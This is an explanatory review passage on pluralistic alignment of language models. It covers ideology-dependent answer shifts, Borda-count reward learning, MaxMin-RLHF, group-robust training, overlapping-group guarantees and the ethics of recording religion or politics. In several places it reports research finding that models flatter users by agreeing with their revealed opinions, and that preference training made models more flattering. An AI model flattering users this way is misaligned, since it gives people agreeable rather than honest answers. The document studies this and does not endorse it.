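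The table shows five of the eight models in the main comparison. The percentages are partial eta squared, which is the variance due to one trait divided by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance that remains after accounting for all the traits, the topic and the country.

| Model | Gap between answers to liberal and conservative users | Ideology | Strongest other trait |
|---|---|---|---|
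| Qwen 3.6 27B | 1.48 points | 27% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.47 points | 37% | 1.9% |
| Command A | 0.83 points | 15% | 1.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.68 points | 10% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.61 points | 18% | 0.2% |

The researchers measured how far the models moved, but not whether they moved towards what real liberals and conservatives think. The results therefore don't show that developers should group people by ideology.

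Percentages like these can be large just because a model's answers vary so little within each group. If real liberals and conservatives are one point apart on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points within each camp, ideology accounts for 15% of the variance. If a model reproduces the one-point gap exactly but its answers have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points within each camp, ideology accounts for 50%, because the model makes each camp look far more united than it is.

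The gap may also be wrong. If a model stereotypes all conservatives as opposing climate policy, its answers will change a lot when someone calls themselves conservative. The researchers took their neutral questions from national election surveys, so someone could check this by comparing the models' gaps with those between the real voters who answered the surveys.

Flattery is another possible explanation. The questions were about the model's own view, not the user's, so a model with a settled view had no reason to change its answer. Earlier research has found that models tend to agree with users who reveal their opinions, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues describe their results as consistent with that. To separate flattery from stereotyping, a user could tell the model that a neighbour is conservative and ask it to predict the neighbour's view. The model would have nobody to flatter, so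 an exaggerated answer would point to stereotyping. If the model predicted the neighbour's view accurately but changed its own view only for conservative users, flattery would be the more likely explanation.

The comparison between traits is also uneven, because a political label, unlike an age, already states some of the user's opinions. The smaller effects of age, race and education might be a good sign, since a model that changed its view of gun control because the user was Black would be stereotyping, which many people would find offensive. The study didn't treat religion as a separate trait, and its invented users didn't state a nationality, so the results can't show whether ideology has a larger effect than either.

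Leaving ideology out of the prompt wouldn't stop models from adapting to it, because people reveal their politics in their choice of words. The researchers asked matched questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The answers switched to the opposite side of the issue in 17% of pairs for the seven open models and 4% for the three closed ones. A developer who never asks users about their politics should still test whether the model gives left-wing and right-wing users different answers.

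## How the choice of groups changes what a model is trained to do

Developers can also use groups during training to decide whose preferences a model learns and how to handle conflicts between them. Ordinary training ignores groups and favours the answers that win the most comparisons. Training that protects the worst-off group can favour a different answer, which depends on whether the developer groups people by nation, religion or something else.

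### Ordinary training counts comparisons

Most developers train a reward model without telling it who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the reward model then learns. If people compare every pair of answers equally often and the data is unlimited, it ranks the answers by their Borda count, a measure that comes from voting theory:

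Borda count = an answer's average chance of winning against each of the other answers

For example, suppose country A has 40 secular and 20 religious people, and country B has 20 of each. A user tells a chatbot about a loss. Answer 1 pleases every secular person and no religious person, and answer 2 does the reverse. Answer 3 pleases 45% of the secular people and 45% of the religious people in each country. People pick an answer that pleases them over one that doesn't, and otherwise pick at random.

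| | Wins against answer 1 | Wins against answer 2 | Wins against answer 3 | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | – | 60% | 57.5% | 58.8% |
| Answer 2 | 40% | – | 47.5% | 43.8% |
| Answer 3 | 42.5% | 52.5% | – | 47.5% |

Training therefore pushes the model towards answer 1, which pleases none of the 40 religious people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule. Suppose all the religious people pretend to like answer 3 best and answer 1 least. Answer 3's Borda count rises to 68.5%, answer 1's falls to 53.3%, and 45% of religious people now get an answer they like. Anyone who later studied the data would wrongly conclude that religious people don't want a religious reply.

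Comparisons also show which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentioning the grants takes away 0.1 units of benefit from each well-off student, who make up 80% of the total, and gives each of the other students 5 units. Mentioning the grants then benefits students by 0.92 units on average, but leaving them out wins 80% of the comparisons. The researchers proved that no fixed method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. Recording students' incomes would show who disagrees, but not how much the answer matters to each student.

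A developer can at least detect hidden disagreement without recording anyone's group. The same researchers trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one number. They used two sets of choices, one from people judging helpfulness and one from people judging harmlessness. The answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores on the separate sets, but only 53% on the two combined. The drop shows that something unrecorded affected people's choices, but it doesn't identify who disagreed with whom. Here too, the hidden difference was in the instructions people received, so the method may be less sensitive to disagreement between social groups.

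### Training for the worst-off group

The max-min rule chooses the option whose worst-off group is best off. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned it into a training method:

1. Choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that best predicts their recorded choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
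4. Score the chat model's answers with every reward model and find the group with the lowest average score.
5. Adjust the chat model to raise that group's score, then return to step 4.

A developer who has recorded people's nation or religion can skip the sorting and train one reward model for each recorded group.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on constructed groups, using GPT-4 to simulate annotators with different preferences. When two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times larger, the reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

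They then compared trained chat models with the original one. The max-min model won 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. A model trained on the ten-to-one data with a single reward model won 55% and 45% of the time, respectively. The test had only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about seven points, but the minority's 15-point gain is large.

Constructed groups can also make the problem too easy. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated people wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. A developer can't expect the same result when groups want opposite things. For example, no reply to a grieving user can both invoke their faith and leave it out.

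Step 4 is also harder than it looks, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score from one group's reward model changes none of that model's predictions, but it could stop the group from ever counting as the worst off. Before using the rule, a developer has to decide what makes two groups equally satisfied, and can't work that out from people's choices.

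Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do without separate reward models. They train the chat model directly on people's choices and include each person's group in the prompt, so different groups can get different answers. Each group also has a weight, which grows faster when the model predicts that group's choices badly:

new weight ∝ old weight × e^(step size × loss)

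The loss measures how badly the model predicts the choices. The program rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 0.9 and 0.5, and the step size is 1. After one round, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the weights would reach 0.98 and 0.02, and the model would learn almost entirely from the first group.

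The researchers tested this with a small Google model and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary training, the method improved predictions for the worst-predicted country and narrowed the gaps between countries. The researchers constructed the comparisons used in training by treating a country's most common answer to each question as the preferred one and another option, chosen at random, as the rejected one. If 51% of Egyptians gave one answer and 49% another, the training data for Egypt never showed the second answer as preferred. The method therefore protected the most common view in each country.

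Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method has little benefit when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn, and that it may lower average performance.

A high loss can also mean that a group's members disagree with each other. If they split evenly between two answers, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.69. If 90% of them choose the same answer, the lowest possible loss is 0.33. Training can therefore keep favouring a divided group after the model has learned all it can about it, even though the model could still improve for a more united group. Grouping people by nation is especially prone to this problem, because most disagreement is within nations.

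### Protecting nations can fail religious people

The next table applies the max-min rule to the two-country example. It shows the share of people pleased in the worst-off group.

| Groups the developer names | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Max-min choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries A and B | 50% | 33% | 45% | Answer 1 |
| Secular and religious people | 0% | 0% | 45% | Answer 3 |

A developer who chooses nations as the groups to protect can truthfully report that answer 1 pleases at least half the people in every country, although it pleases none of the 40 religious people. Ordinary training also produces answer 1, so protecting nations doesn't change which answer the model gives.

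Grouping people by religion has the opposite weakness. Suppose answer 4 recommends a bereavement helpline that exists only in country A, so it pleases everybody there and nobody in country B. Overall, it pleases 67% of secular people and 50% of religious people, so a developer who protects religious groups would choose it over answer 3.

In general, a guarantee covers only the groups that the developer has named. Suppose an answer pleases a share s of a named group, and some subgroup makes up a share q of that group's members. Then all we know about the subgroup is that

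share of the subgroup pleased ≥ (s − (1 − q)) / q, or 0 if that is negative

An answer that pleases 90% of a country's people must please at least half of any minority that makes up a fifth of the population, but it could please nobody in a minority that makes up a tenth.

These calculations assume that the model always gives the same answer. If it gave answers 1 and 2 equally often, it would please half the secular people and half the religious people on average, which beats answer 3. But a developer who protects only nations has no reason to prefer this mixture, since the worst-off country stays at 50% either way.

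*TPO* (2026) points out that group-robust training also assumes each group's make-up stays fixed. If the religious share of country B's users rose from 50% to 70% after launch, answer 1 would please only 30% of them.

### Which groups researchers have tested

Many of the newer tests also use constructed groups. *CoPL* (2025) tested its method on people from two or four constructed preference groups. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) created 84 users by giving each two random traits, and added synthetic judgments to PRISM's real ones.

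Results like these may not carry over to real groups, because simulated people's views tend to depend too much on their group labels. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% among simulated people. For confidence in banks, the figures are 1.5% and up to 67%. A method that serves groups well in a simulation may therefore help much less when members of a group disagree.

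Some studies do use real people's groups. *MixDPO* (2026) breaks down its results on PRISM by age, gender, education and employment. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) draws representative panels by lot from PRISM's participants and trains models on the panels' choices. The paper notes that public preference datasets rarely record demographics in as much detail as PRISM does, which helps explain why tests with real groups are scarce.

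*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) uses real American groups from the opinion test OpinionQA and finds that some are harder to match than others. But it scores an answer by the share of a person's group that chose it. This treats the group's typical preference as each member's own, so the test can't reveal harm to a minority within a group.

These studies don't answer the question raised by the two-country example. To answer it, researchers would have to train two models on the same people's choices, one with nations as the protected groups and the other with religions, and then check how well each model serves secular and religious people in every country.

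### Protecting combinations of groups

One remedy is to define each group by both nation and religion. In the example, this produces four groups, and the max-min rule again picks answer 3. But groups shrink quickly as a developer adds attributes. Five countries, six religious categories, four age bands and three political camps make 360 combinations, so a dataset of 3,600 people would have an average of ten people in each.

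Suppose an answer would please exactly half the people in each of the 360 combinations. In samples of ten people from each, the answer would appear to please 10% or fewer in about four combinations by chance alone. The max-min rule would then favour groups that only appear to be badly served.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, found a way to protect overlapping groups without splitting people into every combination of groups. Their program keeps a separate mix of answers for each named group, such as Indians or Catholics. An Indian Catholic receives a blend of the two groups' mixes, and their choices help update both. The possible error for a group roughly halves when four times as many of its members take part, and naming more groups increases it only slightly.

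The guarantee compares what a group gets with the fixed answer, or fixed mix of answers, that would suit it best:

distortion = average benefit from the group's best fixed mix / average benefit from the model's answers

At 1, the group does as well as its best fixed mix would allow. Higher values are worse.

The researchers tested this on real people's ratings of four coffees, with overlapping groups based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the method that accounted for groups, 1.28 with a method that ignored them, and 1.12 when coffees were chosen at random. Ignoring groups raised the average benefit across the population but served the worst-off group less well than random choice did.

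In another test, an AI model played people of different ages and educational backgrounds rating explanations of why the sky is blue, and the corresponding figures were 1.07 and 1.36. In both tests, the researchers already knew that some of the groups had unusual preferences, so the gains may be smaller for groups that a developer picks for other reasons.

The method also can't make up for naming the wrong groups. In the two-country example, a developer who named only nations would see a perfect score for answer 1. Its distortion is exactly 1 in both countries, because no single answer or fixed mix of answers would please more people in either.

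Research on subgroup fairness began with a similar problem. Brodkey and colleagues cite 2018 work by Kearns and others, who wanted programs to have similar error rates across many overlapping groups. A program can treat men and women equally, and Black and white people equally, yet still treat Black women badly. Checking thousands of combinations helps, but researchers can only combine attributes that someone recorded. If nobody recorded religion, checking every combination of age, sex and nationality may still miss a problem that affects religious people.

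*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) applies fairness rules to reward models, partly so that they predict people's choices equally well in every sensitive group. A developer could achieve this by making predictions worse for the best-served group, which would help nobody, so it's also important to check how well the model predicts choices in each group.

A developer can also cope with small groups by collecting more data from them. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) shows that maximising the average benefit can leave one group's needs unmet even when the budget would have covered everyone's. Another option is to use fewer attributes at a time. *Demographic Pluralism* selects attributes relevant to each question and generates several viewpoints within each group. For example, people could be grouped by religion for a question about grief and by age for a question about pensions.

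### Letting people's choices define the groups

A program can also find groups from people's choices, as in steps 2 and 3 of MaxMin-RLHF. In the two-country example, each person's choice between answers 1 and 2 reveals whether they are secular or religious, so the program could separate the two groups without any record of religion. It might also find groups that no developer had thought to name.

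This works only with enough data about each person. The table shows how often a program would place someone in the correct one of two equally large groups by counting which reply the person chose more often.

| Choices recorded per person | Groups pick the spiritual reply 70% and 30% of the time | Groups pick it 55% and 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 59% |
| 15 | 95% | 65% |
| 225 | Almost 100% | 93% |

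Gaps as small as the one in the last column are likely when the candidate answers are as similar as those Zhang and colleagues found. Few datasets contain hundreds of choices per person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) had about six conversations for each PRISM participant it included. In a dataset of judgments about summaries of Reddit posts, only 40 people made at least 50 judgments.

Sharing information between people reduces the amount of data required. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes a program that learns the groups and their reward models at the same time, instead of first estimating each person's preferences from very little data. It separated people with different preferences better than simpler methods did. *LoRe* (2025) doesn't assign people to groups at all. It learns a few reward models that everyone shares and gives each person their own mixture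 of them:

person's score for an answer = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

The program can then fit a new user's weights from a few choices.

So far, such weights have shown little benefit on data from real people. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each person's weights into a part everyone shares and a personal part. They used English-language choices by 200 people in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The shared part raised accuracy on new comparisons from 64% to 67%. The personal part changed it by less than 0.1 percentage points and brought no improvement even for people with at least 250 comparisons. For new users, weights based on only five comparisons made predictions slightly worse. The researchers found no reliable gain on PRISM either.

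LoRe did worse in this test than the reward model it started from. Its published accuracy was higher, but Eldagla and colleagues report that a data preparation bug affected those figures, citing correspondence with LoRe's developers.

When the researchers added an artificial personal preference to PRISM's data, the new method's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So the method can detect strong differences in the form it looks for, but real differences may be weaker or take another form. The method also relies on a reward model trained to give one score for everybody to describe each answer, and that description may leave out some of what people disagree about.

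An experiment with real users had a similar result. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years for a blind comparison of four versions of a Llama model.

| Version | Picked first after one reply | Average rating compared with the generic model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on each person's own choices | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everybody's choices together | 28.5% | +4.3 |
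| Generic model | 22.0% | – |
| Prompt with details about the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on pooled choices produced about three quarters of the gain in ratings. The prompts did badly largely because they led to shorter replies. For a typical user, collecting choices from diverse people mattered more than adapting to the individual. But these results are averages over all participants, and a small minority could gain much more from personal training without noticeably changing the averages.

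### Who can speak for a group, and who may record it

A grouping that predicts preferences well may still be the wrong one for setting a model's rules. Nations have laws, courts and regulators even when their citizens disagree with each other, and many have elected representatives whom citizens can replace. A chatbot that gives tax or medical advice has to follow the law where the user lives, whatever the user believes. If a developer gets a country's rules wrong, that country's institutions can object and negotiate a change.

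This argument is weaker where a government doesn't answer to its people or mistreats a minority. It also leaves out peoples such as the Kurds, who live in several countries and have no state of their own. And a parliament's right to make laws doesn't make it an authority on which reply will comfort a grieving person.

Grouping people by religion or ideology may capture the deeper conflicts, as religion does in the two-country example. For some believers, an insult to their faith may be much worse than a mistake about local customs. But it's often unclear who can speak for a faith or a political camp. Catholics often disagree with their bishops, Sunni Islam has no single leader, and political parties mostly work within one country. The categories can also overlap. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), for example, lists "Jewish" under both race and religion.

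Recording people's religion or politics is also risky. A leak could endanger a convert or a dissident, and a model given the label may stereotype the user. Groups learned from people's choices carry the same risks, because sorting people by whether they choose spiritual replies in effect infers their religion.

People seem to find it more acceptable to be asked for their preferences than to have them inferred. Participants in PRISM-X rated methods that rely on their stated preferences or judgments at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history. For example, a chatbot could ask whether a user wants replies to mention faith, without asking which faith they belong to. The answer would probably be a better guide to the replies they want than their religion would be.

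*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues against averaging over groups. It suggests comparing demographic groups mainly to find where averaging does the most harm. Individual adaptation suits replies that concern only the person who reads them. It also has risks, because people don't always reward what is good for them. In PRISM-X, training on people's choices made the models more flattering and more likely to act like a friend.

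Adapting a model to each user can't settle rules that apply to everyone, such as whether the model will draw a religious figure or write satire about a politician. If one user wants the model to refuse and another wants it to comply, giving each their own version doesn't resolve the conflict, because the first user objects to what the model does for the second.

Someone therefore has to make a collective decision. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a jury of personalised reward models, each representing a real annotator. The models use the kind of personal weights that gave no reliable improvement in tests by Eldagla and colleagues. If the weights carry so little information, the simulated jurors may vote almost alike even when the annotators strongly disagree.

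A jury of real people could disagree openly and explain why, but whoever selects it by lot still has to decide on which attributes it should match the population. A jury matched by nation and age could, by chance, have hardly any devout members when it decides how a model should treat religion.
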